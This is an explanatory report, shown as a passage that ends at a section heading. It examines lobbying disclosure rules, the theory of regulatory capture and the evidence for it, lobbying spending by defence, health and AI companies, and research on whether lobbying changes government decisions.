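# Lobbying and regulatory capture in defence, health and technology: effects on nuclear, pandemic and AI policy

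## What are lobbying and regulatory capture?

Lobbying is communication with public officials, directly or through hired representatives, that aims to influence their decisions. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own efforts steer its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Companies that build nuclear weapons, sell vaccines or train artificial intelligence models all spend heavily on lobbying the governments that regulate them or buy from them. Lobbying is lawful and routine, and some of it gives officials information they need. Showing that these companies have captured their regulators requires evidence that their efforts caused such a shift in regulation, which a list of meetings or a spending total cannot provide.

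Companies also put money into politics in ways that are not lobbying. A campaign contribution goes to a candidate or a party. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Public relations addresses the public, even when the company also hopes to influence officials. The US *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written message to a senior official, a member of Congress or congressional staff, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, rules, federal contracts or nominations. The definition excludes speeches, articles, broadcasts, testimony to a congressional committee, work on an official advisory committee and written comments on a proposed rule. An industry can therefore make some of its most important arguments to government without lobbying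 in the legal sense.

### What lobbyists must disclose

The Act counts a person as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Small sums are also exempt. Under the US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a law firm work for the same client. One contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 per cent but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

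Those who do register must file a quarterly report listing the issues they raised (with bill numbers), the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted, the names of the lobbyists, and income or spending to the nearest $10,000. They do not have to name the officials they spoke to or say which side the client took. But they must list any senior government or congressional post that a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, which makes the filings a useful source on the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries those posts oversee or buy from.

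Reported lobbying totals can overlap, and two companies with the same total may have spent the money on different activities. A company's total includes its payments to outside lobbying firms and the lobbying share of its dues to any trade association (a body that lobbies on behalf of many companies in one industry), so adding together the totals of companies, firms and associations counts some dollars twice. The total also includes the cost of sending a chief executive to Washington to see an official, even if the executive is not a lobbyist. If a company runs advertisements urging citizens to call their representatives, it must normally count the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees. However, US House of Representatives guidance also lets organisations report under tax-law definitions, which include appeals to the public and lobbying of state governments but cover fewer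 federal officials.

Campaign contributions are reported on a separate form twice a year. Super PACs file with the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. Working out what one company spends on politics therefore requires combining several sources, and some spending, such as most advertising, may not appear in any of them.

The European Union regulates lobbying by restricting access to its institutions. Its guidelines describe registration in the EU Transparency Register as voluntary, but the EU institutions have agreed to close certain activities to anyone who has not registered. At the European Commission, the EU's executive, decision-makers and their closest advisers may meet only registered interest representatives and must publish information on the meetings, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). Registrants provide their policy interests,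 lobbying expenses, membership of EU consultative bodies such as expert groups, and the staff responsible for public affairs, all of which goes into a public database, according to Dialer (2026), a policy paper on foreign lobbying. With these records, outsiders can trace meetings at the Commission in a way that US filings do not allow. The weakness is that each institution sets its own conditions. The member states' offices in Brussels, through which national governments negotiate EU laws, may adopt similar rules but do not have to.

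### Why an industry might want regulation

Companies complain about regulation so often that it seems odd to suppose they want it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that they frequently do, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, though it has become the standard reference for the idea.)

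The state can coerce, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use this power: getting subsidies, keeping out new competitors, hampering substitute products (or promoting complementary ones) and fixing prices. Subsidies are the obvious choice, but they often serve an industry poorly because new firms enter and claim a share. Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that refiners preferred the quota because they did not have to share it with newcomers. As an example of keeping out competitors, Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

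In return for these favours, the industry gives political parties the votes and resources they need. The resources include campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains a determined opponent in each. Most of the voters who benefit from the refusals won't notice, because each favour would have cost each of them little and finding out about it takes effort.

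Stigler's own evidence for his theory was modest. He first tested it on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results fit the theory, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. Stigler also tested the theory on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and architecture, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

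Stigler's account depends on an explanation of why small groups organise and large ones do not, which he took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) starts from the fact that everyone in a group benefits from a favourable policy whether or not they helped pay for it. A member will therefore bear the whole cost only if their own share of the gain exceeds it, that is, if F × V > C, where V is the group's gain, F is the member's fraction of it and C is the cost.

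Suppose a rule is worth $50 million to each of the two firms in an industry and costs 200 million citizens one dollar each. A lobbying campaign for or against the rule costs $2 million. Either firm would gain enough to pay for a campaign alone, but a citizen who did so would spend $2 million to save one dollar. As a result, no one pays to oppose the rule, even though citizens lose twice as much in total as the firms gain.

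Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains this by "selective incentives", which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Unions can make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations can offer members insurance and journals. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for them.

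### How to tell whether capture has happened

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that a generation of economists followed far too readily Stigler's advice that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Nearly every policy makes somebody richer, so researchers who look for winners will find some. Historians have been careless too. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while the supervision remained "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

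Carpenter and Moss's own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should then do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
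- show that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive or a benefit is not enough to prove capture, since an industry can gain from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence or from a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting this high standard, but even there they find proof of the airlines' part elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they believe false accusations are far more common. That seems a reasonable trade-off for scholars, but for citizens a lack of proof does not establish innocence, especially where companies and agencies keep their dealings private.

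Defining the public interest causes the most trouble in practice. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to define it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the purposes that Congress has written into statute as one workable standard. This works well for an agency that enforces an established law, but it helps little when the industry shaped the statute or the legislature has not yet passed one.

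In a hypothetical case, a law tells an agency to keep accidental leaks from high-security laboratories as rare as is practical. The agency's scientists find that yearly inspections would prevent many leaks at small cost, and the agency drafts a rule to require them. The laboratories' trade association decides, in a memo that later becomes public, to push for inspections every five years, and it gives the agency cost estimates that it knows are inflated. The agency cites the estimates, adopts the five-year interval, and gives way to the same tactics at the next two revisions. This meets the test for capture because the law defines the public interest, the rule departs from it, and the memo and false estimates link the departure to the industry.

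The same five-year rule could also come about without capture. The head of the agency might have argued against frequent inspections for a decade, taken office under a government that promised fewer of them, and announced the interval before the association commented. The association might then have lobbied hard for the rule, spent heavily and celebrated when it passed. The policy may be just as bad and the industry just as pleased, but the charge of capture fails because the officials already agreed with the rule. To sustain the charge, a critic would have to show that the industry had deliberately cultivated the officials' opinions at the public's expense.

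Capture can also be weak or strong. It is weak when industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. If a rule could have been worth 100 to the public and lobbying cuts that to 60, the capture is weak; if lobbying cuts it to minus 10, it is strong. Moss and Carpenter judge that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. The distinction matters because Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate, and repealing a weakly captured rule would lose the public the benefit it still provides.

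An industry can also want deregulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies get rules weakened, or left unenforced, to save money. One of their examples of how officials have loosened rules is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Federal bank regulators used it in the 1990s and 2000s to stop states applying their mortgage laws to national banks. The scale from weak to strong capture is hard to apply when an industry stops a rule before anyone has written it, because there is no regulation to compare with having none. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based partly on interviews with policy experts, counts missing regulation as a possible result of capture, which seems right for a new technology.

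An industry can influence its regulators in several ways. The most familiar is exchange, in which officials get campaign money or political support and the industry gets favourable decisions; threats of lawsuits or political retaliation can have the same effect. Information capture arises because officials depend on the industry for facts and analysis, which it can select, withhold or supply in unmanageable quantities. Career ties can also influence officials, who may hope for a job with a regulated company or have just left one. Cultural capture occurs when officials share the industry's outlook or social circle, or look up to its leaders. It involves no exchange of favours, and officials may not realise that it affects their judgement. Through agenda-setting, an industry influences which problems and options officials consider before they draft a rule. Wei and colleagues count 15 mechanisms,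 including indirect ones that run through academics, journalists and private standards bodies. They also stress that influence alone is not capture, and that regulators of a technical field need industry's expertise. Disclosure law covers direct contacts and some career moves, but not a shared outlook.

### Why rare catastrophes are a hard case

Nuclear war, a severe pandemic and an AI disaster have features that make capture easier to achieve and harder to prove. The first is that the potential victims struggle to organise. Olson's consumers could in principle join a group, but the people a catastrophe would kill do not know who they are, and some are not yet born and so cannot vote or pay dues. The companies, by contrast, know exactly which contract or rule is at stake.

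Regulators also get little feedback on rules meant to prevent rare disasters, whereas a regulator who sets air fares badly will hear about it within months. Suppose a lax rule doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over a 30-year career, an official has a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no disaster under the strict rule and a 97 per cent chance under the lax one. Almost all officials would see no disaster under either rule and conclude that the rule was fine. This undermines the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, because any claim that policy has departed from the public interest must rest on estimates of risk that the industry can dispute in good faith. The same uncertainty should make people who allege capture cautious, because they have no disaster to cite as evidence.

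Secrecy also makes the third part harder. Much of the important information about nuclear weapons is classified, and governments and companies keep some of the important information about pathogens and AI models confidential. The definitions in the US Senate text of the disclosure law exempt any communication that a lobbyist could not report without revealing legally protected information. They also exempt communications that a federal contract requires. This covers much of the routine communication between a weapons maker and the department that buys from it, but not attempts to win a new contract or change policy.

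The people who best understand a warhead, a vaccine production line or a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) often work for the company that makes it, have worked there before or hope to in the future. A government that refuses their advice may write rules that do not work, but one that takes it may have no one else who can tell when the advice is wrong.

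## How much do the three sectors spend on lobbying?

Organisations reported spending $5.08 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, the first yearly total above $5 billion. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that spending rose 14 per cent from 2024, the largest rise since quarterly disclosure began in 2008. The health sector spent $868 million, about a sixth of the total. Weapons makers and AI companies spend much less, though both are increasing their spending quickly.

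The table's rows are not directly comparable because they come from counts that cover different groups of companies and different periods. The total for 2026 is from LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a tally of the official filings. The drug industry figures are from OpenSecrets, as published by the news site The Fulcrum (2025). For defence, *$1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Benefits Top Contractors* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), covers Lockheed Martin, Huntington Ingalls, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* and *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) cover the technology sector. Both are by Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Figures for the largest spenders come from Sludge's *Lobbying Hits Record Highs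 Under Trump* (2025), Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republishes an OpenSecrets analysis, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

| Who spent it | Period | Reported federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 2025 | $5.08 billion | OpenSecrets |
| All organisations | 2026, to the latest quarter reported | $4.33 billion | LegiList |
| Health sector | 2025 | $868 million | OpenSecrets |
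| Drug and health products industry | January to June 2025 | $226.8 million | The Fulcrum |
| PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association (largest in health) | January to September 2025 | $29.7 million | Sludge |
| Six large weapons contractors | January to March 2026 | $21.2 million | POGO |
| Lockheed Martin (largest in defence) | 2025 | $15.7 million | Truthout |
| Eight technology companies | 2025 | $71 million | Issue One |
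| Eleven technology companies and their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million | Issue One |
| Meta (largest in technology) | 2025 | $26.3 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Lockheed Martin had sales of about $75 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, so lobbying took about 0.02 per cent of sales at Lockheed and a little over 0.01 per cent at Meta. PhRMA has no comparable sales because it is funded by its members' dues. Cost is very unlikely to stop a large company from lobbying more, but it does limit the groups on the other side. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on issues including biased algorithms and surveillance, spent $1.8 million in 2025, and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund spent $50,000, according to Truthout.

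### Health

Drug and health products companies have long outspent every other industry on lobbying. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the health policy researcher Olivier Wouters found that the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2018, an average of $233 million a year. The Fulcrum, citing OpenSecrets figures, reports that the industry has ranked first in all but one quarter since 2010. In the first half of 2025 it spent almost as much as it used to spend in a year, though inflation explains part of the increase.

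The Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* reports that "the health sector" spent $384 million on lobbying in 2024. That figure probably covers only the drug industry, because the passage is about pharmaceuticals and the whole sector spent more than twice as much a year later. Comparisons between years are reliable only if the figures cover the same group.

The sector is also divided. Hospitals, doctors, insurers and the pharmacy benefit managers who negotiate drug prices for insurers often fight the drug makers over who should pay for what. According to the data service Legis1, the American Hospital Association reported spending $27.2 million on lobbying in 2025, the insurers' association AHIP $19.6 million and the benefit managers' association $15.2 million. Much of this lobbying concerns Medicare, Medicaid and drug prices, so the $868 million does not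 measure the industry's spending on pandemic policy.

### Defence

The six contractors in POGO's count spent about $21.2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would spend about $85 million over the year. Lockheed Martin spent more than $4.7 million that quarter, and Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, spent nearly $2 million. The group also includes Northrop Grumman, which builds the new US intercontinental missile. OpenSecrets lists defence among the sectors whose lobbying grew fastest in 2025, and Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, found that filings mentioning defence rose 14 per cent that year.

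Weapons contractors have one main customer, and its decisions can be worth thousands of times what they spend on lobbying. For 2027, the Pentagon has requested $26 billion more than current spending for three missile systems on which Lockheed is the main contractor. If Lockheed made a 10 per cent profit on the extra money, it would earn $2.6 billion. At its recent pace, Lockheed spends about $19 million a year on lobbying. A year of lobbying would pay for itself even if it raised the chance of the increase by only one percentage point.

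This arithmetic explains why a contractor would lobby, but it cannot show that lobbying produced the request. The United States used up large stocks of munitions in its war with Iran, and POGO accepts that some of the increases are meant to replace them. (POGO also discloses that one of its own centres has opposed raising the defence budget without more oversight.)

### Technology

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry. It remains the largest spender among technology companies, but its spending has levelled off. It reported $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), $5.99 million in the second (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs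 talk antitrust*, 2026). That makes $19 million in nine months, slightly below the pace of 2025.

The growth in lobbying spending is coming from companies that build AI models or the chips for them. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent nearly $3 million in 2025, up almost 70 per cent. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $3.1 million that year, more than four times its 2024 total, and spent even more in the first half of 2026.

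POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds the chip designer Nvidia to these two. The three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta's spending alone came to nearly four-fifths of their combined total in the third quarter of 2026.

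Anthropic's spending has probably risen so fast in large part because of government action, judging by its filings. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its first-quarter filing lists defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", as Axios points out. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on the company, and the second-quarter filing lists export controls. Companies lobby more when officials threaten them or offer them something, so a rise in spending around the time of a decision does not show that the spending caused the decision.

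The totals also do not show what a company asked for. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight than others, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

### The European Union

Organisations on the EU register are asked to estimate their lobbying costs each year. In October 2025 two groups critical of corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the digital industry's entries and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone declared about €10 million. In 2021 Corporate Europe Observatory put the drug industry's spending at €36 million or more.

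The gap between the two counts is wide enough to suggest that technology companies outspend drug companies in Brussels, though the counts are four years apart and both rely on what the companies chose to declare. One plausible reason is that the EU has passed several major laws on digital services and AI, while national governments still set most drug prices.

### Why totals for the same year disagree

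Bloomberg Government puts total federal lobbying spending in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. LegiList puts it at $5.33 billion, about $250 million more than OpenSecrets does. All three use the same filings, which are hard to total mainly because companies and the lobbying firms they hire both report the same fees.

In 2025 lobbying firms reported $2.81 billion in fees, and organisations that lobby for themselves reported $3.34 billion, which together come to $6.16 billion. To avoid double counting, LegiList uses only the larger of the two figures for each organisation, which lowers the total by more than $800 million.

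The same problem affects the figures for individual companies. Legis1 gives Meta $30.0 million for 2025, Lockheed Martin $17.5 million and Microsoft $12.9 million. Other counts give $26.3 million, $15.7 million and $10.1 million respectively. Legis1 warns that an organisation with both in-house lobbyists and outside firms "can be counted more than one way". Each of these companies hired at least 15 outside firms, so double-counted fees are the most likely explanation for the higher figures.

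Trade association dues create a second overlap. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million in dues to an association that spends 40 per cent of its income on lobbying. Each company includes $400,000 of its dues in its own report, and the association reports the full $4 million. Adding the eleven reports together gives $8 million, although only $4 million was spent. Issue One's total of $20 million for eleven technology companies and their associations combines both kinds of report, so it may be too high. Its total for eight companies in 2025 excludes the associations, which avoids this double counting.

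Comparisons over time are safer within a single source. By LegiList's count, lobbying spending changed little between 2008 ($3.48 billion) and 2016 ($3.30 billion), then rose by more than 60 per cent by 2025, partly because of inflation. Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) argues that inflation-adjusted spending had peaked in 2009 and that 2025 probably matched or exceeded that peak.

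### Why nobody can total nuclear, pandemic or AI lobbying

US lobbying disclosure reports list issues but don't break down the money by issue. A *Lobbying Report (2025)* signed by John Tierney, who heads the arms control group Council for a Livable World, has one box for money covering all three areas it lists: the budget, foreign relations and defence. Under defence it lists missile defence, the new intercontinental missile, a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, warheads and their plutonium cores. Under foreign relations it lists US relations with China, Russia, Iran and others. The same two lobbyists appear under all three headings.

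An arms control group works mostly on nuclear weapons, so its total lobbying spending is a rough guide to what it spends on nuclear policy. For a large contractor, the total is close to useless for this purpose. Lockheed Martin reported spending $3.91 million in the last quarter of 2025 on subjects ranging from combat aircraft and hypersonic weapons to wildfire technology, according to a filing partly reproduced by the data site Quiver Quantitative. If a filing like this also mentions a nuclear programme, the nuclear share could be almost nothing or almost everything, so the total is only an upper limit.

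Estimates of AI lobbying depend heavily on the method. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI. Its reporters searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "GPU" and "robotics", and counted all the income on every filing that matched. This method overcounts because a filing that mentions AI may mostly concern taxes or trade, but it also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbying staff. A company total such as Anthropic's $3.1 million includes both in-house staff and outside firms, but it covers lobbying on every subject and only one company.

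The total is much larger if it includes all lobbying by organisations that lobbied on AI. Lobbyists reported representing 774 such organisations in 2025, according to the OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout. Those in health and finance alone spent $503 million on lobbying of all kinds, much of it on long-standing concerns such as Medicare payments and bank rules. Lockheed Martin also belongs among the 774, because one of its filings listed AI in the same line as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter. Depending on the definition, "AI lobbying" in 2025 could mean the $6 million that OpenAI and Anthropic spent, the $130 million that lobbying firms earned or a sum above $500 million.

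Some of that money is spent lobbying against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against companies that train models on music, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, close to what Nvidia paid.

### Influence that lobbying totals leave out

Many people who advise companies on politics never register as lobbyists. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its "messaging strategy". Forbes Tate is one of the top 20 firms by AI-related income, but it has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. This appears to be legal, since a firm can sell a lot of political advice without meeting the test for registration. Bloomberg Government, which reported the arrangement, says the total spent on influencing AI policy is impossible to quantify.

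LegiList counted 15,088 registered lobbyists in 2008 and 14,274 in 2025, although reported spending rose by half over the same period. Growth in lobbying advice from people who don't register could explain part of the fall, but the filings cannot confirm this.

Lobbying of state governments is mostly missing as well. Companies disclose it under each state's rules, if the state requires it. This omission matters most for AI, because many of the AI proposals that companies oppose are state bills.

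Companies also pay for research and public debate. Issue One argues that technology companies have used "strategic philanthropy" and public relations to shape research, journalism and policy work long before a bill reaches a vote. Grants to universities and think tanks do not count as lobbying, even when the recipients later advise officials, so lobbying filings do not show who received the money. Issue One is a campaign group with a stake in the argument, and a grant does not prove that the research is biased.

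Executives' access to political leaders may be worth more than anything in the lobbying filings, which do not record its value. Executives from Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing and Northrop Grumman have met President Trump at the White House to discuss weapons production, according to POGO. Trump hosted a dinner there in September 2025 for executives of OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies. The investor Marc Andreessen advises Trump, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reported paying outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025.

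### Do the same organisations lobby and fund campaigns?

Most US organisations that lobby or make campaign contributions do only one of the two. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2018 with records of contributions from organisations and their political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass limited sums to candidates. About 34,000 organisations lobbied without contributing, about 9,500 contributed without lobbying, and only 3,427 did both. The study puts this last group at 6.3 per cent of the total, but the share is about 7 per cent without the some 7,500 organisations that registered and then did neither. In any single year, the overlap was 10 to 15 per cent.

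The few organisations that both lobbied and gave to candidates accounted for about three-quarters of all lobbying spending. They each spent an average of $403,000 a year on lobbying, against $64,000 for organisations that only lobbied. Contrary to a common belief, the typical interest group gets its meetings without giving candidates anything, but this finding applies much less to the companies in this section. By POGO's count, Lockheed Martin's PAC gave $542,000 to members of the main congressional defence committees and subcommittees between January 2025 and March 2026, and Huntington Ingalls' PAC gave them $305,000.

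The study also leaves out gifts that executives, employees and lobbyists make as individuals. Its method would exclude the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave to a super PAC that supports Trump. That is more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025.

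## Does lobbying change what governments do?

Lobbying changes some government decisions, but usually only a little, and researchers can seldom say which ones. Most of the evidence comes from the US Congress, because disclosure laws there provide data on lobbying. Researchers know less about how lobbying affects regulatory agencies, and least about proposals it may have kept from being introduced.

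### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little on US politics if money could buy policy. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while the government controlled spending and regulation worth hundreds of billions.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that, three decades later, political contributions were still puzzlingly small compared with the government money at stake. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. That is roughly one dollar for every $10,000 of contracts. By an earlier estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved the sugar subsidy in 1985, which was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. Returns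 that high should lead many companies to contribute as much as they can. Yet 40 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC), and only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

The simplest explanation is that contributions buy very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on how contributions affect votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They then ran their own test, using the 0-to-100 scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, gives House members for voting its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 points for a change in the party holding the seat. When they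 compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most political giving is a kind of consumption, closer to a charitable donation than to an investment. The average individual donor in 2000 gave about $115 and can hardly have expected a subsidy in return.

Enjoyment of politics explains individual donations well but lobbying badly. Companies and trade associations account for more than 84 per cent of what interest groups spend on federal lobbying, according to *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013). A company that hires 15 lobbying firms must expect something in return, yet even the largest spenders devote a tiny fraction of their sales to lobbying. It remains unclear why they don't spend far more if lobbying works.

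### Why comparing winners with losers proves little

Checking whether policies pass more often when companies lobby for them can be a badly misleading test of lobbying's influence, as the data in Kang (2015), *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, show. Kang tracked 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, and recorded whether the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable industries lobbied for or against each one. None of the 78 policies that all four industries ignored became law. Policies passed more often when opponents lobbied as well as supporters (13.8 per cent) than when only supporters did (8.4 per cent).

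The more likely reason for these figures is that both sides lobby when a bill has a real chance of passing, not that opposition helps it pass.

Lobbyists also often approach politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who votes their way after a meeting might have done so anyway. Contributions can come after a vote, as a reward for it. Lobbying can also look less effective than it is. A company facing a popular bill that would ruin it may spend heavily and still lose, and its lobbying will seem to have had no effect even if it halved the bill's chances of passing.

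Counting victories is difficult as well. Kang describes a bill to promote domestic energy production that failed, but Congress moved its solar tax credit into the 2008 law that bailed out the financial industry. A researcher who counted bills would have recorded a defeat for the solar companies, although they had won. Kang dealt with this by comparing the wording of bill sections and following each policy from one bill to the next. That method does not help with another problem, which Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) raise in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*. Companies often lobby to prevent a change, and when they succeed the law stays the same.

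### Three accounts of how lobbying works

Economists have mostly thought of lobbying as an exchange, in which a politician receives money, support or a future job for making a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Political scientists have put more weight on information, since a legislator can learn from a company even while allowing for its bias. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, describe research in which agencies favour an industry because the industry would otherwise withhold what it knows.

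*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposed a third account, describing lobbying as "a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence, and legislative labor" to carefully chosen legislators. A member of Congress supports more causes than their staff have time to pursue. A lobbyist who drafts an amendment or finds out how colleagues will vote lets the member do more on that issue. This help may change the member's priorities without changing their opinions.

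Interviews for *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) illustrate this kind of work. One organisation sorted the members of the House into 223 firm opponents of its policy, 131 firm supporters and 81 who were undecided or mixed, and gave the list to allied members who were rounding up votes. A congressional aide on the same issue recalled working with the organisation to list members for the aide's boss to approach, so it is hard to say who was lobbying whom.

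The three accounts differ on whom lobbyists should approach. If lobbying is exchange, lobbyists should not spend money on politicians who would vote their way anyway. If it is persuasion, they should mostly approach politicians who are open to changing their minds, though in some newer theories they inform allies who then persuade colleagues. If it is a subsidy, they should approach their allies. De Figueiredo and Richter report a growing consensus that lobbyists approach both allies and undecided politicians but leave firm opponents alone. This fits poorly with a pure exchange theory, but it does not rule out exchange with undecided politicians or payments to allies for extra effort.

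### Does lobbying pull politicians away from voters?

If lobbyists work mainly with politicians who agree with them, the effect on democracy depends partly on whether those politicians' voters agree too. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) tested this on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. It estimated opinion on each issue in each congressional district from large surveys, and placed interest groups on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on the groups' public statements on bills.

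Serlin and You found that groups tend to lobby legislators from districts that share their politics, whether conservative or liberal. In their strictest comparison, when opinion in a district moved right by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual voters' views differ), the groups lobbying its representative were about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative. This relationship is weak, but it is the opposite of what exchange theories predict. They also estimated that lobbying moved legislators' votes slightly closer to opinion in their districts.

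There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to weapons, pandemics or AI. First, lobbyists do not have to disclose which legislators they meet, so Serlin and You inferred the contacts from lobbyists' personal campaign contributions. People tend to give money to politicians they agree with, which could produce some of the match, although the inferred contacts are consistent with lobbying on bills that the same legislators sponsored. Second, voters care about the four issues enough for large surveys to cover them. Far fewer voters have a settled view on missile procurement or the sharing of virus samples, so a legislator who gives way to a company on those issues has less to fear from voters.

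Earlier research was less reassuring. A 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which Serlin and You discuss, found that wealthy Americans and business groups had substantial influence on US policy, while average citizens had little or no independent influence. Serlin and You also cite research on Switzerland that compared legislators' votes with referendum results. Legislators with ties to industry groups were more likely to vote against their constituents, and those with ties to groups such as environmentalists were less likely to. Serlin and You object that Gilens and Page included only 42 national organisations, and that the Swiss researchers did not know what the groups wanted on each vote. These objections are fair, but the findings may also differ because the studies measured different things. For example, a legislator can follow local opinion on every recorded vote while a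 committee quietly drops a proposal that most of the country supports.

### Do better-funded groups win?

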